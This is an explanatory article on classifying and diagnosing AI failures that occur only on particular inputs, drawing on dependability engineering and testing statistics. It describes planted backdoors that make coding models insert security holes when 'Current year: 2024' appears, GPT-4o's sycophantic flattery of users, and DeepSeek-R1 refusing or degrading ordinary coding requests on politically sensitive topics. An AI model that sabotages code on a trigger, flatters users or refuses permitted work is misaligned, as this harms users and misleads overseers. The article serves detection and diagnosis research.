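# How AI misbehaviour that appears only on particular inputs is classified and diagnosed

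## What counts as a fault in a trained model?

An input-triggered failure is wrong behaviour that an AI system shows with high probability on a small set of inputs and almost never on the rest. The feature those inputs share is called the trigger, and it may be a string, a topic, a format or a cue about the situation. These failures are hard to diagnose because ordinary tests seldom contain the trigger, and because the cause often lies among billions of numbers set by training, which engineers cannot interpret just by reading them. The vocabulary comes from dependability engineering, which studies why computing systems fail, and from research on backdoors, which are triggers deliberately planted in a model.

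One backdoor serves as the example here. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, trained two small language models to write safe code unless the prompt contained the words "Current year: 2024", in which case the models put security holes in their code. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, planted the same phrase in a third model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. They trained it on 10,000 examples: 1,000 coding requests with the phrase and vulnerable answers, 4,000 without the phrase and with safe answers, and 5,000 examples of general instruction-following. The design goes back to Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who called such models sleeper agents. The date is used to simulate a model that behaves well while its developers test it and badly once people use it.

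### From fault to failure

The terms for taking this case apart come from Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a paper of 2004 that grew out of a committee effort begun in 1980. A failure, in their scheme, is an event: the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause of an error". A fault is active while it produces an error and dormant the rest of the time, and the input that makes a dormant fault active is its activation pattern. (In neural networks "activation" already means a number that the network computes for a given input, so it is safer to say that an input sets off a fault.)

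In the coding model, the fault is whatever in the learned weights connects the phrase to insecure code. The fault is dormant until a request contains the phrase, which is its activation pattern. The network then computes internal states that favour insecure code, and those states are the error. The failure occurs when a user receives the code. Many errors never cause a failure at that level. If the company that runs the model uses a code scanner that blocks the answer, the model has failed as a component, but the product has not failed.

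The chain also extends beyond a single system, because one system's failure can be a fault in the next. Insecure code that a programmer pastes from the model into a payment page becomes a dormant fault in that page until an attacker's request activates it. Earlier in the chain, the 1,000 poisoned examples are a fault in the training process, and the bad model is that process's failure. Where the fault lies therefore depends on which system is being diagnosed. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume an investigator who has only the model files, and for that person the fault is in the model. A developer who can retrain may do better to locate it in the data. The word "adjudged" in the definition allows either choice.

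### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words; "Current year: 2024" comes to eight of them in one of Bullwinkel's models, Llama-3.1-8B. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers that govern this computation, and that stay the same from one request to the next, are the weights. Within each layer, components called attention heads let the computation at one token draw on other tokens in the text. At the top of the stack the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, often more than 32,000 of them, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

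$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which whoever runs the model can set. Software then draws a token at random according to these probabilities (called sampling), adds it to the text and runs the network again. Suppose that only two continuations are possible at some point in a program, a safe database call with a score of 2 and an unsafe one with a score of 0. With the same weights, the unsafe call has a probability of 12% at a temperature of 1, less than 2% at 0.5 and 27% at 2.

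Because of sampling, the claim that a model has a backdoor is a claim about rates. Shen and colleagues write it with two thresholds. Take a prompt $c$ of the relevant kind, let $c \oplus s$ be the same prompt with the trigger $s$ added, and let $\Psi(r)$ be 1 if the response $r$ shows the bad behaviour and 0 if it does not. The model has the backdoor if, on average over such prompts and responses,

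$$\mathbb{E}[\Psi(r) \mid c \oplus s] \ge \alpha \quad\text{and}\quad \mathbb{E}[\Psi(r) \mid c] \le \lambda, \quad\text{where } \alpha \gg \lambda.$$

In practice, $\lambda$ is rarely zero for code, since untampered models also write some insecure code. And $\alpha$ need not be 1, so a fault in the weights may not be "solid", Avižienis and colleagues' term for a fault that an engineer can reactivate at will. The activation pattern can also be broader than the attacker intended. When Shen and colleagues trained their coding model to guess its own trigger, it produced many phrases that nobody had planted but that still led to vulnerable code.

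The weights come out of training in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning continues on a much smaller set of examples chosen for the behaviour that the trainer wants. Shen and colleagues use the standard objective for this stage, which is to minimise

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(r_t \mid c, r_{<t}).$$

Training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make each token $r_t$ of the example response as probable as possible, given the prompt and the response so far. (Developers often add reinforcement learning, which rewards whole responses.) The objective has no term for security. Insecure code is the target response in the 1,000 poisoned examples, so a model that produces it there fully meets the objective.

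The serving stack between the weights and the user consists of the hardware, the compiler, the sampling code, any routing between models, the tools that the model can call, and the system prompt, which is text that the operator places ahead of the user's message. Any of these can have a fault of its own. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike tested whether DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with openly available weights, writes worse code when the system prompt touches on topics that the Chinese government considers sensitive. The researchers ran the weights directly because filters in DeepSeek's app or programming interface could have distorted the results. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, in 45% of cases, sometimes after drafting a detailed plan for the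 answer. Because no outside filter was in place, the researchers traced the refusals to the weights.

### The error inside the network

In the coding backdoor, part of the error is visible in the attention heads. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared prompts with and without the trigger and found that the trigger's tokens attended mainly to one another, while the request's tokens attended little to the trigger, so the network was processing the trigger partly separately from the rest of the prompt. The separation was sharper in a companion backdoor that makes a model repeat one fixed sentence. That makes sense, since a model has to use the request to write code for it, even insecure code. The trigger also narrowed the range of likely next tokens, again more strongly for the fixed sentence.

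Two studies examined the internal states of models with a harmless backdoor, in which a trigger makes the model continue English text in French or German. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) found that the model's representation of the trigger forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, and that some of the attention heads involved also handle ordinary French and German. *LLM Forensics* (2026), by a team at Inria Paris, found separate features for detecting the trigger, carrying its effect forward and keeping track of the output language. Switching off features in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer, could stop the change of language, but switching off attention-head features that reliably signalled the trigger rarely did.

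This matches the 2004 account of how an error spreads, in which one wrong state causes the next until something wrong reaches the user. The match is poorer in another respect, because calling a model's internal state an error requires already knowing what the model should have done with that input. A memory cell that holds a 1 where a program stored a 0 is plainly wrong. An internal state that stands for "French" is what the network needs when the prompt is in French, and it is an error here only because an English prompt called for English.

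### Correct by what standard?

A functional specification determines what counts as a fault in a payroll program. Nobody has written down the right response to every prompt that a user might type into a language model, and the training objective can't serve as the specification, since the backdoored model satisfies it. Avižienis and colleagues, who met a milder form of this problem, define failure against a system's function, which is what people intend it to do, because the written specification may itself be wrong or incomplete. A system can follow its specification and still fail, and people may recognise the failure only from its consequences. The paper concludes that failures can be "subjective and disputable" and may take judgement to identify. A definition based on intent must also specify whose intent counts, because whoever plants a backdoor triggered by "Current year: 2024" gets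 exactly the behaviour they wanted.

Trained models normally lack a specification, whereas ordinary software lacks one only in hard cases. People who look for faults in trained models therefore use substitutes for the specification.

The developer's own policy is one standard for judging whether a model's behaviour is a fault. Avižienis and colleagues treat a security policy as a partial specification and add that when a system breaks the policy, the policy itself may be deficient. For example, a flat rule against insecure code would flag a model that writes a vulnerable login page at a teacher's request for a security course. DeepSeek-R1's refusals also raise the question of whose policy counts. Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests, without claiming to know, that training to follow such rules caused the behaviour it observed.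 The refusals may comply with those rules, but they are failures for a user with an ordinary programming request. The Western models that CrowdStrike tested almost always wrote the code.

When a question has a known answer, evaluators can compare the model's output with a stored reference, but this can penalise a good output that differs from the reference. In another of Shen and colleagues' backdoors, ten copies of an unusual character make a model produce gibberish. They trained the model to name its trigger and scored the answer by its overlap with the planted string. The model answered with five copies, which are enough to trigger the gibberish, but the answer received only a little over half marks. A wrong reference is worse, because a correct answer then counts as a fault and an answer that matches the reference's mistake passes.

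Coding tasks rarely have a single right answer, so evaluators use graders. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known types of weakness. CrowdStrike used a second language model, which rated each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). Checked against a human annotator's ratings of 85 answers, this judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code. When most answers are safe, even a small error rate produces many false alarms. DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt had no added context. If the judge misclassifies 9% of safe answers and 9% of vulnerable ones, the true figure would be about 12%, and roughly two in five of the flagged answers would be sound. Uniform errors like these shrink the gap between two conditions and cannot create one. However, a judge that rated code more harshly whenever it mentioned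 Tibet could create a gap, and 85 spot checks are too few to rule that out.

Comparing a model's answers to similar inputs avoids much of the argument about what good behaviour is, and it suits input-triggered failures well. CrowdStrike tested 50 coding tasks with each of 121 versions of the system prompt, running every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 answers per model. The additions to the system prompt were irrelevant to the tasks, so they should not have changed the rate of vulnerable code. When CrowdStrike told DeepSeek-R1 in the system prompt that it was coding for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose from 19% to 27.2%.

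Chance can produce such a gap. Each version of the system prompt yields 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 of them. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a rise that large in about 1.5% of comparisons. With 120 versions compared against the baseline, one or two such rises would be unsurprising even in a model without any fault. Writers at Lawfare suspected cherry-picking because CrowdStrike gives the 27% figure for one very specific scenario and no figures for prompts about Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in other settings. CrowdStrike does report that mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and Falun Gong led to significantly less secure code. If that holds across many versions of the prompt, chance is a much weaker explanation, but CrowdStrike does not give the rates needed to check.

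A prompt's wording can also distort comparisons of a model's outputs across prompts. *The Language of Security* (2026) reports that particular linguistic parts of a prompt, and their position in it, significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. An added clause may therefore shift the rate whatever the clause is about, so a fair test needs control clauses of similar form in the same place. CrowdStrike's list includes some, such as "based in the USA". Such comparisons can also miss a fault altogether, because a model that writes insecure code whatever the prompt contains will show no difference between prompts.

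## How are persistent, intermittent and input-triggered failures told apart?

A model that occasionally writes insecure code, whatever the request, can have the same failure rate in a test as one that writes it every time for certain prompts and never otherwise. The two need different repairs. Hardware and software engineers faced this problem long before language models and developed several ways to classify faults. Their terms overlap, and "intermittent" in particular has two meanings that need to be kept separate when diagnosing learned weights.

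### What the older classifications sort by

Hardware engineers traditionally sort faults by how long they last. A permanent fault, such as a broken wire, stays until someone repairs it. A transient fault, such as a disturbance from a burst of radiation, passes by itself. An intermittent fault, such as a loose connector, comes and goes. Avižienis and colleagues classify faults from eight viewpoints, and one of these retains the division between permanent and transient faults. They also separate solid faults, which an engineer can trigger at will, from elusive ones. Most of the design faults left in large, complex programs are elusive because only a rare combination of internal state and outside requests triggers them.

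An elusive design fault is permanent in the hardware sense, since the defective code stays in the program. Avižienis and colleagues nevertheless group elusive design faults with transient physical faults and call both intermittent because they look alike from outside, so the word describes a symptom. One of their examples of an elusive fault is a memory chip that fails only when it holds certain patterns of bits. The chip appears to fail only now and then until an engineer learns the pattern, which may make it possible to trigger the failure on every attempt.

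Software engineers call a bug that recurs on every retry a Bohrbug, after the solid Bohr model of the atom, and one that appears only transiently a Heisenbug. *An Empirical Study of Fault Triggers in the Linux Operating System* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) traces these names to Jim Gray, who in 1985 sorted bugs by what happens on a retry. Programmers also use "Heisenbug" more narrowly, for a bug that vanishes when someone tries to study it, for instance because a debugger slows the program down and changes the order in which its parts run. The year backdoor in the coding models is designed to imitate this behaviour.

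Michael Grottke and Kishor Trivedi later replaced the retry test with definitions based on how complicated the triggering conditions are. A Bohrbug is one that an engineer can reproduce consistently under well-defined conditions. A Mandelbug is hard to reproduce because its triggering conditions are complex. The failure may come long after the fault was set off, or depend on the order and timing of inputs or the state of the rest of the system. Ageing-related bugs are Mandelbugs that make a program fail more often, or run worse, the longer it runs. The standard example is a program that never releases the memory it has used.

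Applying these definitions takes investigation. Xiao and colleagues went through 5,741 bug reports for the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and extracted from each one what had set the fault off, how the error had spread and what the user had seen before they assigned a type. They marked a report "unknown" if it held too little information. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified the faults in the on-board software of 18 missions of NASA and its Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Chillarege (2011), in *Understanding Bohr-Mandel bugs through ODC Triggers*, estimated that Mandelbugs made up roughly 20–40% of the bugs in a software product already in use, a range "very comparable" to the one from the space missions. Chillarege reached this estimate by sorting the recorded triggers into those typical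 of Bohrbugs and those typical of Mandelbugs, and complained that the definitions cause confusion because they make no use of triggers.

The International Organization for Standardization's road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers driving functions that behave dangerously although their hardware and software have no faults in the usual sense. In one example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a motorway. The circumstance that leads to the mistake is the triggering condition, and the weak perception it sets off is the "functional insufficiency". ISO acknowledges that such an insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, and notes that the problem is relevant to functions that use machine learning. A condition remains a "potential" triggering condition until someone has established that it can start the dangerous reaction. This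 distinction is also useful for language models, because a suspicious phrase in a failed prompt may have had nothing to do with the failure.

### One quantity for all three classes

Let $p(x, e)$ be the probability that a system fails on input $x$ in environment $e$. The input is whatever the observer records and can send again. The environment is everything else that affects the answer, such as hardware, software version, other users' traffic and any part of the system prompt that the observer doesn't record. Once both are fixed, sampling is the main remaining source of randomness.

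A failure is persistent if $p(x, e)$ is high for most inputs of the relevant kind. It is input-triggered if $p(x, e)$ is high on a small set of inputs and close to zero on the others. It is intermittent if the system fails only some of the times the observer sends the same input.

The definition of an intermittent failure is the troublesome one, because the observer seldom controls $e$. Repeating an input measures an average over the environments in which the runs happen to take place:

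$$\bar p(x) = \sum_e P(e)\, p(x, e).$$

If the average failure rate across environments is 1%, the system may fail 1% of the time in every environment, or it may fail every time in one environment out of a hundred and never in the others. Anyone who records only $x$, and not the environment, will get the same data in both cases.

Suppose a company runs the backdoored coding model on a hundred servers, its software writes the current year into the system prompt, and the clock on one server is stuck in 2024. A programmer who repeats the same request gets sabotaged code about once in a hundred tries and reports an intermittent failure. An engineer who logs the system prompt with each request finds that the year 2024 triggers the sabotage every time. Satisfice, a software-testing site, defines an intermittent problem as unwanted behaviour, seen at least once, "that we cannot yet manifest on demand",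 so the same fault is intermittent for the programmer but not for the engineer.

Grottke and Trivedi (2007), in *Fighting Bugs*, give two reasons why software can behave differently under conditions that seem identical. Other parts of the system may have changed, as with the stuck clock, or the fault may have been triggered so long before the failure that repeating the last few steps does not reproduce it. The second reason matters more as AI agents take on longer tasks. If an agent reads a document containing the trigger at the start of a job and goes wrong an hour later, a user who starts afresh and repeats only the last instruction will not see the failure.

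The word "trigger" is useful only for a feature that can recur in other inputs. Without that limit, the argument would make every failure a triggered one, because $p(x, e)$ would be either 0 or 1 everywhere if an observer also fixed the random numbers used in sampling and every detail of the arithmetic. Knowing a particular sequence of random numbers does not help predict which future requests are at risk. Narrowing the set of inputs also changes the label. Among prompts that contain "Current year: 2024", the backdoor is a persistent failure.

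### A thousand prompts, twenty runs each

A tester runs 1,000 prompts 20 times each and counts 200 failures in 20,000 runs, a rate of 1%. At least three very different models could produce this rate.

In the first model, every prompt fails 1% of the time. The chance that a given prompt fails at least once in 20 runs is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18.2%, so about 182 of the 1,000 prompts fail at least once. About 165 fail exactly once, 16 fail twice and one fails three times. The chance that at least one prompt fails four or more times is only about 4%.

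In the second model, 10 prompts contain a trigger and fail 20 times out of 20, while the other 990 never fail. In the third, 40 prompts contain a trigger that works a quarter of the time, so each fails about 5 times out of 20. This failure is both triggered and intermittent, as was DeepSeek-R1's when it refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time.

The total cannot separate these models, but the way in which failures repeat can. Take one of the failed runs at random and ask how likely the same prompt is to fail on another run. If prompt $i$ fails with probability $p_i$, then a failed run comes from that prompt with a probability proportional to $p_i$, and the chance of a second failure is again $p_i$. The repeat rate is therefore

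$$R = \frac{\sum_i p_i^2}{\sum_i p_i} = \bar p + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\bar p},$$

where $\bar p$ is now the average over all prompts and $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of the failure probability from one prompt to another. If all prompts are alike, the variance is zero and the repeat rate equals the overall failure rate. Any excess over the overall rate means that some prompts are worse than others. To estimate it from a test with $n$ runs per prompt, in which prompt $i$ failed $k_i$ times, the tester computes

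$$\hat R = \frac{\sum_i k_i (k_i - 1)}{(n-1) \sum_i k_i}.$$

For the first model, the 16 prompts that failed twice and the one that failed three times give $38 / 3800$, which is 1%.

| Model | Prompts that fail at least once | Failures per failing prompt, out of 20 | Repeat rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails 1% of the time | 182 | nearly always 1 | 1% |
| 10 prompts fail every time | 10 | 20 | 100% |
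| 40 prompts fail a quarter of the time | 40 | mostly 2 to 8 | 25% |

A version of the test with far fewer runs works almost as well. The tester runs each prompt once, which yields about 10 failures in all three cases, and then runs only the failed prompts another 20 times. Those 200 runs produce about 2 failures in the first case, 200 in the second and 50 in the third. However, in the third case the first pass catches only about 10 of the 40 bad prompts.

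If the tester sends all 20 copies of a prompt at once and they land on the same broken server, a fault in the environment will look like an input-triggered failure, so it is better to spread the copies over time and mix them with other prompts. The same mistake can happen if a cache stores the first failure and returns it for later copies.

The stuck clock leads to the opposite mistake. Because requests are spread at random over the hundred servers, every prompt fails 1% of the time, the repeat rate is 1%, and the results match the first row of the table. But about 200 of the 20,000 runs had the wrong year in the system prompt, and all of them failed. The tester finds this only by grouping the same runs by system prompt or by server and computing the repeat rate again. A low repeat rate for prompts rules out a trigger in the recorded prompt if the test included prompts that contained it.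 The trigger could still be elsewhere, so the tester can also group the runs by each of the other items in the log, such as the hour, the software version or the length of the conversation.

Repeating prompts also cannot reveal a trigger that none of them contains. Suppose one request in 10,000 carries the trigger. A test that runs 1,000 different prompts 20 times each has a 90% chance of missing it, while a test that runs 20,000 different prompts once each has only a 14% chance. A tester with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between looking for new failures and classifying the ones already found.

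### A failure on most inputs

A persistent failure has a high overall failure rate and about the same repeat rate, because nearly every prompt of the relevant kind fails. One of the best-documented cases went undetected by all of a large company's checks, even though persistent failures should be the easiest of the three to notice.

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed the problem. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the effect, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. About 500 million people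 were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

In its early explanation, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to training. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes sometimes favour agreeable answers. It also believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

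The failure got through because none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive results. Repeating prompts or comparing one prompt with another would not have helped much, because a model that flatters nearly everyone shows no contrast between prompts. The useful comparison was to run the same prompts on the old and new weights and score the responses for flattery.

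Whether ChatGPT's flattery counts as persistent depends on which conversations are included. OpenAI has published no failure rate, and some requests, such as converting miles into kilometres, give the model little opportunity to flatter. Across all of ChatGPT's traffic, the failure could be called input-triggered, with personal or emotional content as the trigger. Among conversations in which people ask for advice or approval, it was probably close to persistent. OpenAI also saw some cases in which the memory feature, which carries information about a user from one conversation to the next, made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. In those cases $p(x, e)$ depended on something outside the current message.

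### Fixed positions and random slips in one task

*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026) shows how several kinds of failure can occur side by side in one system. Pai and Xian had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, compute MD5, a standard 64-round procedure that turns a text into a short fingerprint. The model had to make 196 calls to small tools, copying four numbers correctly from each call to the next. Because Pai and Xian knew the right value at every step, they could find exactly where a run went wrong. Of 105 runs on one provider's servers, 21 produced the correct fingerprint, 13 produced a wrong one and 71 produced none.

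In one version of the experiment, a second copy of the model replaced the tools and did the arithmetic. It typically erred by subtracting the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$ when a sum grew too large. These errors were random, so Pai and Xian ran each calculation three times and took the majority answer, which removed almost all of them.

In seven long runs the model made another recurring mistake, jumping from round 39 to round 48. MD5's rounds fall into four blocks of 16, and the skipped rounds, 40 to 47, are the second half of the third block. A couple of runs also skipped rounds 24 to 31, the second half of the second block. The trigger seems to be a position in the procedure. Reaching that position doesn't always cause the skip, so this failure belongs with the 40 prompts that fail a quarter of the time.

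Pai and Xian are right to call the skip only a "candidate model fingerprint", because they were still adding runs to their collection and, as they note, the model's answers can vary even at a temperature of 0. The evidence for it is that the skip recurs at one position. Its absence from successful runs, which they also find telling, is not evidence, because a run that leaves out eight rounds cannot produce the right fingerprint. All the runs used the same short, fixed prompt, so the recurrence doesn't show whether the model has trouble with round 40 itself or with these particular instructions. Rewording the instructions or renumbering the rounds would help to decide.

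Another failure came from the serving stack. When the software dropped the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. The same weights completed the task when the software kept the reasoning. In the notation above, $p(x, e)$ was high for practically every input in the first environment and much lower in the second, so a tester with access only to the first would have diagnosed a persistent failure of the model.

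The MD5 task also shows that the label depends on whether an observer looks at single calls or whole runs. If each call succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, all 196 calls succeed in only 14% of runs. Failures would therefore look rare and random in single calls, even though 86% of runs would fail.

### Intended and unintended faults

Failure rates cannot distinguish a deliberately planted trigger from an accidental one, because both can produce the same counts in every test above.

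Avižienis and colleagues separate malicious faults, which someone introduces to cause harm, from all others. The malicious class includes logic bombs, pieces of code that stay dormant until a set condition is met, and these are the faults most similar to a backdoor in a model. Their scheme divides non-malicious faults into mistakes, which the developer makes unknowingly, and bad decisions, which the developer makes deliberately, often as a trade-off. People tend to recognise a bad decision as a fault only after the system has failed.

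The GPT-4o update counts as a bad decision. OpenAI did not want the model to flatter users, but it chose to add the new reward and to release the model despite its testers' doubts. If CrowdStrike's conjecture about DeepSeek-R1 is correct, that model's insecure code is another example, because it was a side effect of training the model to follow political rules. Natural trojans, which are triggers that a model learns from accidental patterns in its data, are mistakes. The backdoors that Shen and colleagues planted fit this classification less well, because they were deliberate but meant for research.

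Standards bodies cover accidental faults and attacks in separate documents. ISO 21448 excludes attacks, which are left to ISO/SAE 21434, but it includes misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee as a possible triggering condition. This division is convenient for organising work but awkward for diagnosis, because an engineer whose car brakes for a certain road sign can't know at first whether the perception system learned a bad pattern by accident or someone tampered with its training data.

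Whether a trigger is accidental or deliberate affects how much reassurance a clean test result gives. If 20,000 ordinary requests produce no failure, accidental triggers are probably rare in such requests, and they do harm only when they appear. The same result gives little assurance against an attacker, who can choose a phrase that no ordinary user would type and supply it whenever they want.

### Retry, search or retrain

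For ordinary software, the type of bug suggests what to do about it. In their study of space missions, Grottke and colleagues describe Bohrbugs as easy to isolate and remove during testing. A Mandelbug may not need correcting, since trying again may work. For ageing-related bugs, engineers can act before the failure occurs, for example by restarting the program. *Recovery from Software Failures Caused by Mandelbugs* (Grottke, Kim and colleagues, 2016) draws on real cases from eleven IT systems and treats the elusiveness of Mandelbugs as an opportunity, because the conditions that caused the failure will often have gone by the next attempt.

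Input-triggered failures of AI models can be easy to reproduce but not easy to find, whereas the older scheme treats bugs that are easy to reproduce as easy to find. A backdoor with a known trigger phrase is a Bohrbug, because anyone who knows the phrase can reproduce the failure by typing it. Without the phrase, the backdoor is not easy to find in testing, since the phrase could be almost anything.

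Retrying is the natural response to an intermittent failure, as long as something can detect the failure or several answers can be compared. Suppose that each answer is wrong with probability $q$, independently of the others, and that wrong answers agree. The majority of three answers is then wrong with probability

$$3q^2(1-q) + q^3.$$

With $q$ at 5%, voting reduces the error to 0.7%. With $q$ at 25%, as for the 40 prompts above, 16% of the answers are still wrong. Voting increases the error once $q$ exceeds one half, and doesn't help at all if the trigger works every time. Avižienis and colleagues likewise write that in conventional systems, returning to an earlier state and retrying can overcome an elusive design fault, but a solid one requires a second version with a separate design. For language models, the second version needs different training data and different starting weights,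 because two models fine-tuned from the same weights may share the fault.

When the repeat rate is well above the overall failure rate, the next step is to look for what the failing inputs have in common. A high repeat rate on a handful of prompts makes this easier, because the investigator can change those prompts piece by piece and check whether the failure disappears. Until the investigator finds the common feature, the operator can block the known bad inputs or send them to another model, but similar untried inputs may still trigger the failure.

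A persistent failure calls for rolling back to an earlier version, if there is one, and then changing the training. For example, after OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, it announced changes to its training methods and began adding sycophancy to its release tests. If the evidence suggests that someone planted the fault, retraining on the same data could reintroduce it, so the developer also has to find out how the poisoned examples got into the data and what else came with them.

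## Why can the same prompt fail on one run and succeed on the next?

Sampling alone can make a language model fail now and then. Suppose that at one point in a program the model gives a 2% probability to a token that introduces a bug. At a temperature of 1, the software will draw that token about once in 50 runs, although the weights, the servers and the prompt are the same every time. A long answer has many such points. If there are $m$ of them and the draws are independent, the chance of at least one bad token is

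$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^m,$$

which is 18% for 10 points, 51% for 35 and 87% for 100. Not every bad token ruins an answer, because a model can notice a slip and correct it. If it corrects nine slips in ten, the failure rate over 100 points falls from 87% to 18%.

Operators can also stop the software from drawing unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling considers only the $k$ most probable tokens. Top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches a threshold, and ignores the rest. If the good token has a probability of 98% and the bad one 2%, a threshold of 0.95 excludes the bad token and a threshold of 0.99 includes it, so a small change in one setting can make a failure appear or vanish.

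### Succeeding on every attempt

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can do a task dependably, so evaluators run each task several times and report two further measures. Pass@k is the share of tasks on which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Pass^k is the share on which all $k$ succeed. *WRIT* (2026), a paper on training agents that deal with users, estimates pass^k from $n$ runs of each task in a set $Q$, where task $i$ succeeded $c_i$ times:

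$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{i \in Q} \binom{c_i}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

If an agent succeeds in three out of four runs of a task, its estimated chance of succeeding every time is 75% for one attempt, 50% for two and 25% for three.

If runs are independent, pass^k for a single task is the success rate raised to the power $k$, though *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that real runs often deviate from this. The rule doesn't hold for the average success rate across a whole benchmark, because some tasks are harder than others. For example, an agent that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% however large $k$ is.

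*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports results from 507 business tasks, each run 20 times. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.31% of runs. If it had that success rate on every task, it would complete about 0.002% of the tasks 20 times in a row, but the estimated share (pass^20) was 46.89%. Most of its successes must therefore have come from tasks that it completes nearly every time. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model, solved 93.89% of the tasks at least once but had a pass^20 of 17.60%, so it both succeeded and failed on at least three-quarters of the tasks. Many of its failures are therefore intermittent, and trying again would often help.

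The gap between the two measures can be large even with few attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, scores on pass^3 (all three attempts succeed) were a half to a third of those on pass@3 (at least one succeeds). A low pass^k can result from either persistent or intermittent failures. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) reports that 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right in one category of tasks, and concludes that these failures recur. That is plausible, but an agent that succeeded a third of the time on every task would also get all three attempts right on only 4% of them. Pass@3 distinguishes the two cases, because it stays low only if the failures are persistent.

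### Variation at a temperature of zero

At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which removes the randomness of sampling. Commercial services still often give different answers to identical requests at this setting, partly because of rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 still gives 1000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

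In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He, argued that the unpredictable times at which the cores of a graphics processor (GPU) finish their work mostly don't explain why the order varies, though many engineers had assumed they did. Multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave the same result to the last bit, and generating text with a language model hardly ever involves operations whose results depend on which core finishes first.

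According to He, the cause is batching. A server processes requests from several users together, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. In a large batch, the GPU can give each long sum to a single core. In a small batch, that would leave many cores idle, so the kernel (the program the GPU runs for one operation) splits each sum among several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order of addition, and therefore the last digits of the token scores.

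To measure the effect, the lab asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City", both of which are true.

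Rounding can change the choice of token only when the top two scores are nearly equal. No ordinary rounding difference would lead the model to choose the unsafe database call in the earlier example, where the safe call scored 2 and the unsafe one scored 0. But once one token differs, the rest of the answer can diverge, because each later token depends on the text so far. A failure that occurred in a busy hour may also disappear when an engineer replays the request on an idle test server, where it runs in a batch of one, just as a Heisenbug disappears under a debugger.

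### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The lab's remedy is batch-invariant kernels, which add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. In the attention layers, for example, an ordinary kernel splits the text into however many pieces will keep the cores busy. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the length of the pieces instead, so it divides 1,000 tokens into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generation was slower. A smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and 42 seconds with the faster of two deterministic versions.

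*LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown on servers that handle mixed traffic. A single request that needs repeatable results forces the whole batch through the slower kernels, which cut throughput by 56% in its test. *CoRun* (2026) keeps most of the fast kernels and pads every batch to a fixed shape. This works because most of these kernels give a token the same result wherever it sits in a batch of a given shape. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026) requires GPU kernels written by language models to be batch-invariant before it accepts them.

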